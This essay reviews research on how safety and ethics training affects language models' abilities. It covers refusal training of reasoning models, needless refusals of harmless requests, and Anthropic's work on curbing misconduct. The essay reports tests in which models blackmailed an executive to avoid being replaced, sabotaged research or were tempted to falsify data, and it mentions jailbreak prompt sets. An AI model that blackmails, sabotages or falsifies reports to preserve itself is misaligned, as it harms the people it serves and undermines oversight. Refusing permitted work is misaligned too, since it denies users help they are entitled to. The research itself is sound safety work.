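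Suppose the likely sensitive words are "nurse", with a probability of 0.3 and an association of 0.8, and "doctor", with a probability of 0.1 and an association of 0.4. Then α = (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.7. If the debiased model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.15, its final probability is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.195. When no sensitive word is likely, the final probabilities come almost entirely from the original model.

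The table shows GPT-2's results on StereoSet's items about religion, using the better of two training settings.

| Model | Language modelling score | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.46 | 58.02 | 74.27 |
| Debiased only | 86.64 | 50.16 | 86.36 |
| Average of the two | 88.55 | 49.98 | 88.51 |

Averaging removed the small loss in language modelling and kept the stereotype score at 50. But human raters noticed little difference in the text the models wrote. Their fairness rating rose only from 3.93 to 4.00 out of 5, and their clarity rating fell from 4.97 to 4.93. Liang and colleagues also found strong trade-offs between fairness and performance in their wider tests.

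Their debiased model was GPT-2 with one extra step, which removes the information a classifier could use to tell which group a sentence is about. GPT-2 was not fine-tuned, so there was no forgetting of the kind Liu and colleagues describe, and the debiased model ran as fast as the original. Averaging with a model fine-tuned on swapped text would mean running two models for every word, and the fine-tuned model's mistakes would still affect the result whenever α was high.

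*Acmite* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter to reduce gender bias and switches it on only when the input resembles a set of stereotype-related concepts. All other inputs go to the unchanged model, so performance on them can fall only if the adapter switches on by mistake. The combined system remained competitive on tests of science questions, school mathematics and physical common sense, but those tests have little to do with gender. Kaneko and colleagues found the largest losses on sentences containing female words, which are the inputs most likely to switch the adapter on.

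## Safety training of reasoning models: the largest measured losses

Developers measured losses from alignment training before reasoning models existed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the largest model's score for translating French into English fell from 39.9 to 26.6, and its score for answering questions about a passage fell from 69.8 to 52.0. Mixing updates on pretraining text into the RLHF raised the two scores to 36.8 and 69.9. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the default strength did not repair the losses, and it lowered the reward.

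Model size had no consistent effect. After RLHF without pretraining text, the largest InstructGPT model lost 17.8 points on the passage questions and the two smaller ones lost 10 to 11. Researchers at Anthropic found the opposite pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their smaller models got worse on a wide range of tests, but those with 13 and 52 billion weights improved when the prompt contained no examples and held steady when it contained examples. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), these gains came without any pretraining text. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that a model with three billion weights got worse at translation and reading as its reward rose during RLHF. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF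 gave the best compromise. It beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, though it also lowered the reward somewhat.

Much larger losses appeared in 2025, when researchers trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which greatly improves its mathematics and science. Refusal data consists of requests to the model itself, and the right response is nearly always to decline, sometimes for legal or privacy reasons rather than moral ones. In the moral-judgement data behind ETHICS or Delphi, each example describes somebody's action, and the verdict can go either way. The refusal results still matter for moral fine-tuning because both kinds of training use many short, similar texts to teach a norm, and both can disturb unrelated abilities.

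### Short refusals and reasoned ones

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned existing reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using two datasets in turn. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every example has the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a brief refusal. In SafeChain, which comes from an earlier paper, the reasoning is long and specific to the request. When a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, for example, the reasoning covers why someone might ask, what the law allows and what harm could follow, and ends in a polite refusal.

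The training was much heavier than in PALMS. It made five passes through the 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.00005, 25 times the rate used in PALMS for the largest GPT-3.

The main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues tested it on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). They also asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that an automatic moderation model classified as harmful.

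| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues report average accuracy losses of 30.91 percentage points with DirectRefusal and 7.09 with SafeChain, though they write both as percentages. s1.1-32B lost 49% of its original accuracy with DirectRefusal and 11% with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model 8 points below Qwen, so it removed more than the whole gain from reasoning training.

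The SafeChain loss is less certain, because it amounts to three AIME24 problems, 14 GPQA questions and 21 MATH500 problems and is reported without margins of error. It contradicts the SafeChain paper, which had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks.

Two other reasoning models built on Qwen-32B-instruct gave a similar picture. Each cell shows GPQA accuracy, then the harmful score.

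| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.6 / 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered every model's accuracy by at least 14 points and almost eliminated harmful answers. With SafeChain, a larger loss of accuracy did not always bring a larger gain in safety. LIMO32B lost 8 points and became slightly more harmful, while DeepSeek32B lost 1 point and became somewhat safer. A DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so Huang and colleagues guessed that a model loses less accuracy when the training text resembles its own writing.

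The harmful score covers a broad range of answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original s1.1-32B found the right word after more than 700 words of reasoning, and its answer counted as offensive. After training on SafeChain, the model wrongly answered that no direct equivalent exists, and after training on DirectRefusal, it refused. Both changes would be losses for someone learning Spanish.

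DirectRefusal also trains a model both to refuse harmful requests and to stop thinking after a single sentence. A reasoning model that stops thinking so early will do badly at competition mathematics, whatever it has learned about harm. A control model trained on 1,000 harmless questions, each with a one-line thought and a direct answer, would show how much of the loss comes from brevity. Huang and colleagues report no such control, so the 31-point loss can't be attributed to the content of the refusals.

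### Rewriting the data in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) generalize the guess about DeepSeek32B. They argue that safety data usually comes from people or another model, and that training on it pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. This fits the evidence from *RL's Razor* that staying close to the model's own predictions limits forgetting. Text from another writer contains more words that the model gives a low probability, and those words cause the largest updates in fine-tuning.

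Their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement or DGR, changes only the data:

1. The model that is about to receive safety training rewrites each example's chain of thought in its own words, and then does the same for the answer.
2. A filter rejects any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or contains phrases such as "here's a rewrite", which show that the model was commenting on the task instead of doing it. The original text takes the place of a rejected rewrite.
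3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning follows, with the same settings as before.

The rewrites can be small. In an example about selling cannabis online, the thought "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." The new answer was still a refusal, but it included a suggestion to sell e-books or courses instead.

Xie and colleagues tested DGR on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, with DirectRefusal and two other datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons for several paragraphs and quotes safety policies. R1-ACT has 959 examples with a fixed three-step structure. In its harmful examples, the reasoning ends with a stock sentence and the answer is blank. In the table, reasoning is the average accuracy on four benchmarks, and safety is the average percentage of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests.

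| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The published recoveries of 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for R1-ACT are also percentage points. Rewriting the data recovered 77% of the loss from DirectRefusal and 58% of the loss from R1-ACT, but only 20% of the loss from STAR-1. Even with rewritten data, the model scored 9 to 16 points lower than it had before safety training.

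The same method helped s1.1-32B. DirectRefusal lowered its average from 68.4 to 47.0, while the rewritten version lowered it only to 60.1. But the rewritten data led to fewer safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards (82.0%, compared with 91.6% with the original data).

The uneven recoveries suggest that repetition in the training data may explain the losses instead. DirectRefusal and R1-ACT both repeat stock sentences, and they caused the largest losses and gained most from rewriting. STAR-1 also came from another model, but its reasoning already varied between examples, and rewriting it helped little. Rewriting brings the text closer to the model's own style, and it probably also varies sentences that the model would otherwise see thousands of times. Having an unrelated model do the rewriting would separate these effects, but Xie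 and colleagues don't report trying it.

### Does the shift cause the loss?

To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues compared each trained model's answers on MATH500 with those of the original s1.1-7B, using two measures of overlapping wording and two of similar meaning. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the answers grew less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, similarity rose on most measures and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

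The direction of both results is clear, but their sizes are uncertain. Training on 600 original examples seems to be the last condition in one series and the first in the other, yet the two scores are 16.4% and 29.0%. Unless the series differed in some other way, chance differences between runs could exceed 12 points.

The correlation is also partly an artifact of the measurement. The original model solved 81% of the MATH500 problems, so an answer that has become wrong will usually be less similar to the original one. A design like the one in *RL's Razor* would avoid this by comparing how much the model's responses to harmful requests changed with how much its math accuracy fell.

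The best result for DGR came from lighter training. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, at a fifth of the earlier learning rate. Safety rose to 98.7%, and average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's 57.8%. So a model can learn to refuse without measurable loss of reasoning. The result doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed, because the comparison run on the original data apparently failed to train. Its scores on all three safety sets matched the original model's exactly.

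*ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a related method that steers a reasoning model towards refusal, has it write its own safety reasoning, and then trains it on that reasoning instead of borrowed text. The paper reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models.

### Taking the conflict out of the gradient

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training method as well as the data. They define the loss they want to avoid as

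safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

The tax is the score before training minus the score after, except that an improvement counts as a tax of zero. A model that drops from 65.5 to 64.8 has a tax of 0.7, and one that rises from 73.4 to 73.8 has a tax of zero.

Supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples first teaches the model to assess a request before responding. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then trains it on a mixture of harmful requests and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning recognises the danger, the whole response is free of harmful content, the reasoning and answer agree, and the answer offers useful advice.

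Each update combines two gradients, s from the safety rewards and r from the reasoning problems. Their dot product, s·r, is negative when a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse. In that case, the method removes the part of s that opposes r:

corrected s = s − [min(0, s·r) / ‖r‖²] × r

Suppose a model had only two weights, with s = (−1, 3) and r = (2, 0). The dot product is −2 and ‖r‖² is 4, so the corrected gradient is (−1, 3) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 3). The safety update no longer changes the first weight, where it conflicted with reasoning, and changes the second as much as before. If s were (1, 3), the dot product would be positive and s would stay the same.

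The correction ensures that a tiny safety step doesn't worsen reasoning. Real steps are larger, so Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the total tax. This limit grows with the squares of the step sizes. But the correction protects only the reasoning problems that go into r. To keep as much of the safety gradient as possible, the method selects the problems that conflict with it least, so it leaves out those that safety training is most likely to harm.

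The table shows results for three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, before and after training. General ability is the average of five benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU (knowledge across many subjects).

| Model size | Safe on WildJailbreak | General ability | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.0 → 98.0 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 13.3 → 13.9 | 41.4 → 40.0 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 → 98.4 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 48.6 → 50.4 |
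| 14 billion | 56.0 → 100.0 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 50.0 → 51.2 | 67.7 → 64.6 |

The average loss is close to zero at every model size, but some individual scores changed more. For example, the middle model's programming score fell by six points, or ten of 166 problems. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while the share of its responses with sound safety reasoning rose from 38% to 73%.

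The gradient correction explains only part of this success. Without it, the middle model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Simpler methods also did little damage in these experiments. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward lowered the middle model's general ability by 3.8 points, and supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered it by 4.0. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, s1.1-7B lost 17.1 points after fine-tuning on STAR-1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the reasoning in STAR-1 and the text that the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models learned from, so the distribution account predicts a small loss for those models. The comparison can't confirm this account, because the two studies used different benchmarks as well as different models.

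Sun and colleagues also tested moral reasoning once, on MoReBench, the benchmark of dilemmas that Zhang and colleagues used for rewards. The SAVeR² model with seven billion weights scored 74.6, ahead of the same model trained on STAR-1 (69.2) or on another safety dataset, RealSafe-R1 (62.0). They give no score for the model before safety training, so it is unclear whether SAVeR² improved its moral reasoning or only harmed it less than the other datasets did.

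### Needless refusals

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous. The original s1.1-7B refused none of them. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half, and after training on R1-ACT, about 19%. These figures seem to be for the original datasets, so they don't show whether rewriting the data reduces the problem.

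Just ten training examples raised average safety from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model could already recognize harmful requests and that training mainly activates this ability. But with ten examples from R1-ACT, needless refusals rose to 56%. The full dataset includes 100 harmless requests that the model learns to answer, whereas these ten were all harmful, so the model had no examples of when not to refuse.

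Needless refusals may explain some of the drop in mathematics scores. Xie and colleagues found that the models relied on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question" when they responded to XSTest, and they attribute the large change in the wording of the MATH500 answers to this habit. If the models refused mathematics problems, part of the measured loss comes from misplaced caution, and the models may still be able to solve those problems. Counting the refusals among the wrong answers would show how large that part is.

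Sun and colleagues tried to reduce needless refusals by adding harmless requests to the training mixture and rewarding helpful answers to them. The table gives results for models with seven billion parameters. The first column averages results over three sets of harmless requests, and the second over two sets of harmful ones.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) |
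|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² without harmless requests | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests | 22.3 | 96.1 |

Adding the harmless requests more than halved the needless refusals and lowered the safety score by about 3 points. This was the best balance in the comparison, but the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as it had before training. The test prompts are meant to look suspicious, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

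The main safety results for the seven-billion-parameter model match those of the version trained without harmless requests. The near-zero loss in reasoning therefore seems to come from a model that refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues don't appear to give mathematics or programming scores for the more helpful version.

These remedies can bring the loss of reasoning close to zero, at least on the benchmarks tested. They have reduced needless refusals but not eliminated them. In the table, every method that made the model safe against more than 90% of harmful requests also made it refuse at least 22% of harmless ones. The safety tax formula leaves out these refusals because it compares scores on reasoning problems, few of which look dangerous enough to refuse.

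## Teaching Claude to reason about ethics

Refusal data teaches a model which requests to turn down, but Anthropic has had better results training Claude on answers that explain why one course of action is better than another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on three million tokens of ethical advice almost eliminated blackmail and sabotage in Anthropic's tests. The paper gives no results for mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so the best evidence about how much such training reduces general performance comes from other groups that trained models in similar ways.

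### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in invented office dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model plays Alex, an agent that reads and sends a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that Kyle, a new executive who is having an affair, will replace Alex with another model later that day.

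The researchers removed the honest alternatives by adding other emails, which imply that colleagues have failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board can't be reached. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. No model misbehaved when the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goal. Unlike ETHICS, this kind of test measures what a model does when nobody has asked it a moral question.

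Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in Claude's safety training caused the misconduct. For the Claude 4 models, that training was almost entirely chat, with no email accounts or other tools to use. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the model acts as AIs do in its pretraining text, which includes science fiction where AIs often behave badly. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Misconduct also fell during later reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without any of the new data, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's rewards were encouraging it.

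### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The researchers first tried to reduce misconduct by training on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI had an unethical way to reach its goal, such as sabotaging a competitor. The researchers sampled responses, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't use it, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

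For the second attempt, they changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding a passage to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In the most effective version, they told Claude to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and argue openly against unjust rules, but to leave the final decision to humans. They then deleted the passage from the training data, so the model learned to respond this way without it. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they enlarged the dataset from 29 million to 85 million tokens.

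The AI rejects the unethical option in both datasets, but it explains its reasons at greater length in the second. In an example from the first, an AI that assesses damage to ships rejects sabotage in one sentence because it would compromise the AI's integrity. In an example from the second, an AI could falsify performance data to survive an unfair comparison. It works through its obligations, decides not to falsify the data, and plans to tell people the comparison is flawed.

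Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. However, the added passage changed the actions too, because the second AI openly protests as well as refusing. A cleaner test would keep each action the same and delete only the explanation, but they don't report one.

### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

Training on near copies of a test makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such near copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

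The researchers therefore built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one conversation, a security engineer at a power company has to get human approval for any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the engineer asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25% for automated responses. Claude asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. It suggests automating only small, reversible measures, and it declines to name a figure because people who know the grid need to make that decision.

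The dataset took six steps to make:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, for example by making the user sound less formal and organised.
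5. Generate a first response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it as closely as possible.

In the table comparing the datasets, the 1% misconduct rate for difficult advice is based on the statement that the last step reduced misconduct 19-fold, but the introduction to the report gives the rate as zero.

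| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | not given | 19% |

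The difficult advice dataset matched one 28 times its size. Training on difficult advice also gave the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where training on the test-like scenarios had not improved the score. The dataset is small by Anthropic's standards but has roughly 100 times as much text as the 80 answers in PALMS, and Claude wrote it instead of a hired professional.

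The dataset barely worked without the final rewriting. Oddly, a temporary instruction like the one in step 5 had been enough to bring the rate down to 3% with the test-like data. Perhaps ordinary reasoning is good enough when the training scenarios resemble the test, but only better responses can teach a model to act on a principle it has learned from giving advice. The rewriting changed both the advice and the reasons for it, so this result also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

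The dataset is also closer to the tests than its format suggests. According to the appendix, the researchers began by telling the model which failure worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and asking it for relevant principles from the constitution.

### Documents and stories about Claude

The third remedy was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model on model-written articles and stories in the style of its original training text. These documents were mainly about Claude's constitution. According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), all of Anthropic's other guidance and training for Claude should be consistent with the constitution.

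To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude list about 100 types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split each into subtypes. One subtype was a French podcast known for scepticism about AI progress. Claude then drafted documents for several thousand subtypes, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrote each draft. A final pass scored the rewritten documents for consistency with the constitution so that the researchers could discard the weak ones. Some documents criticise the constitution. The instructions prohibited inventing facts about the wider world, which the model might learn as true, and using names such as Chen and Smith, which models overuse.

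Models learned the constitution better from documents than from conversations. When the researchers turned the same material into questions and answers, the models remembered less of it and made up more. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chat data full of unfamiliar claims may teach them that an assistant makes things up. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

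They also added about 12,000 short stories (30 million tokens) about AI characters who handle difficult situations well. The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations, while the narration describes their thoughts. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests, yet adding them to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

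Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This result isn't comparable with the fall from 22% to 3%, which was an average over three tests of a finished Claude model. For the blackmail result, the researchers started from a pretrained model, gave it only a little general chat training after the documents, and measured blackmail alone. The document sets contained more than 300 million tokens, about 100 times the size of the difficult advice dataset.

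Experimental models that remembered more of the constitution tended to commit less blackmail, although a model could learn to recite it without acting on it. A smaller gap remained, even in Claude Opus 4.5, between what a model said "Claude" thinks and what it said when asked what "you" think.

### Whether the gains last

Reinforcement learning comes after these stages and could undo their effects. To test this, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were trained on the constitutional documents and then on either general data, high-quality responses to harmful requests, or high-quality answers about Claude's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that started out better behaved remained so throughout,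 and that they also stayed ahead on measures of actively admirable behaviour.

This was a favourable test because the rewards were for harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test. The researchers trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, or on neither. They then gave the copies reasoning training in mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety data.

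The documents about good behaviour still helped on multiple-choice questions close to their subject matter. On tests where the model acted as an agent, all three copies had about the same average score. On most chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same. The blackmail test, which OpenAI counted as a chat test, was one of two exceptions. The copy trained on good behaviour did better on it than the one trained on bad behaviour, but both did better than the copy trained on neither. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any discussion of how AIs go wrong.

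OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AIs in general, while Anthropic used documents that explained a particular character at length, followed by chosen conversations. Both results can be right, but Anthropic's doesn't show that its gains would survive long training on tasks unrelated to harm.

### The missing benchmarks

*Teaching Claude Why* reports no scores on general capability benchmarks in its main text or appendix. Scores for released Claude models can't show how ethical training affects general performance, because each release differs from the last in much more than that training. Comparing two copies of one model, one trained with the difficult advice data and one without, would help show the effect.

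Such a comparison would also make the misconduct results easier to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar project on Gemini 3 Flash, in which some early versions got worse at using tools because the new data contained no examples of tool use. On a safety test, a model that can't use a tool may invent an excuse and appear to be refusing on principle. Similarly, a model that could no longer send email would do well on the blackmail test. A sample of Claude's reasoning after the advice training is evidence against this explanation, because in it Claude considers blackmail and rejects it as a misuse of private information. Testing Claude's tool use after the training would settle whether the explanation is correct.

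In the Gemini project's final runs, the trained models did about as well as the original in side-by-side comparisons of chat responses and on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software. Fine-tuning on advice conversations improved results on all four safety tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them.

For many weeks before the researchers got these results, document training often caused severe losses of ability. They think starting from a pretrained model helped, because it hadn't yet learned chat skills that the documents could overwrite. Mixing the new conversations with ordinary chat data also helped a lot. In one early version, examples of asking for clarification, each reasonable on its own, had together taught the model to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

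*Alignment Pretraining* measures in more detail how training on documents affects general performance. The researchers added articles and stories about well-behaved AIs to the training of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Before any post-training, the share of test questions in which the model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after identical post-training, on tests of knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Easy), school mathematics (GSM8K) and physical common sense (PIQA). The last column averages these and three other benchmarks.

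| When the model saw the documents | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout pretraining | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| In the last tenth of training | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

MMLU scores fell by six points in two of the three versions, although the paper describes them as largely consistent. Training on documents throughout lowered scores by 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA. Each version is a single run, so chance may explain part of these differences. OpenAI, which trained on documents from the same collection, found no significant difference between its three models on science questions from GPQA or on competitive programming problems. It tested them after reasoning training, which may have reversed any earlier losses.

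Conversations like those in the difficult advice dataset probably carry less risk than documents on this scale, because the dataset is small and its long, varied responses are closer to SafeChain's reasoned refusals than to the stock ones that did so much damage to reasoning models. But training on them could do harm that a benchmark would miss. The engineer at the power company asked for a figure and didn't get one. That may have been the right response, but a model that learned to hand every hard decision back to the user would be less useful, and its mathematics score wouldn't change.

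### Two constitutions for one model

One experiment outside Anthropic did run a general benchmark on models trained to follow a constitution. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) wanted a fair way to derive a constitution's principles from what people say. They took the reasons annotators had given for preferring one chatbot response to another, along with survey answers about how AI should behave. Language models rephrased these as principles, grouped similar ones and summarised each group, producing a constitution of ten principles, such as acting impartially and avoiding false or harmful information.

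An earlier method, used for comparison, infers principles from people's choices without their reasons. Nearly all of the ten principles it produced concern style, such as using clear paragraphs. In a survey, 41 of 51 people preferred the first constitution for their own use.

Bell and colleagues then trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each constitution. An instruction-tuned Mistral model answered 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and revised it. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on the revised answers with supervised learning. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each of 4,000 more prompts, GPT-4.1-mini picked the one that better fitted a random principle, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on these choices.

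The table shows the results as percentages. BBQ tests for social bias. Its ambiguous questions don't include enough information to tell which of two people did something, so the correct answer is that it's unknown.

| Measure | Constitution from reasons and values | Constitution from choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.4 | 62.1 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions correct | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| BBQ, clear questions correct | 76.8 | 77.9 |
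| Responses with harmful or violent suggestions | 11 | 37 |

The difference on MMLU is within the margin of error. Bell and colleagues give no scores for Mistral-7B before this training, so the experiment can't show how much alignment reduced performance. It does provide a rough control for moral content, because the two copies' training differed only in the principles used. The result suggests that moral principles reduced general knowledge no more than principles about paragraphs did. The control is imperfect because both copies' instructions for revising answers included refusing unsafe requests.

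The last row shows how much can change while the MMLU score stays the same. It is weak evidence about behaviour in other settings, because the 100 prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and the researchers labelled the responses themselves. Both copies also did badly on the ambiguous BBQ questions. Despite a principle about acting without bias, they named one of the two people more than nine times out of ten instead of answering that the question didn't give enough information.

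### Reasons against examples

Kutasov and colleagues say that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than examples alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their strongest evidence is that a model stopped blackmailing executives after training on examples in which it only advised users. But every conversation in the difficult advice dataset is an example of a good response. The experiments compare examples with more and less careful reasoning, so they can't show what an explanation would achieve without examples.

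Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closer to testing that. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages under a seven-clause charter. They trained models on documents about the whole charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that involved only five clauses. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that was never trained on the charter. For the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%.

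Many of the documents showed an AI applying the clauses. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations of those two clauses with the same amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. Explanation helped, but some of the apparent learning from principles had come from examples in the documents.

The effect was also fragile. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples were consistent with both the charter and a policy of choosing the cheapest crew. Given documents about the charter first, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheaper crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before.

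These results may understate how much ethical reasons can help. The charter ranks crews by criteria such as how many voyages they have had that year, which little in pretraining would lead a model to value. Honesty and respect for privacy appear throughout its training data, so an explanation that appeals to them can draw on more of what the model has already learned. Baines and colleagues also expect that the leading companies have better methods than the public ones they used.

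Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't replace well-designed reinforcement learning and wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They can't fully explain why documents work better than conversations. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's smaller models, and they warn that other developers may get different results from the same methods.

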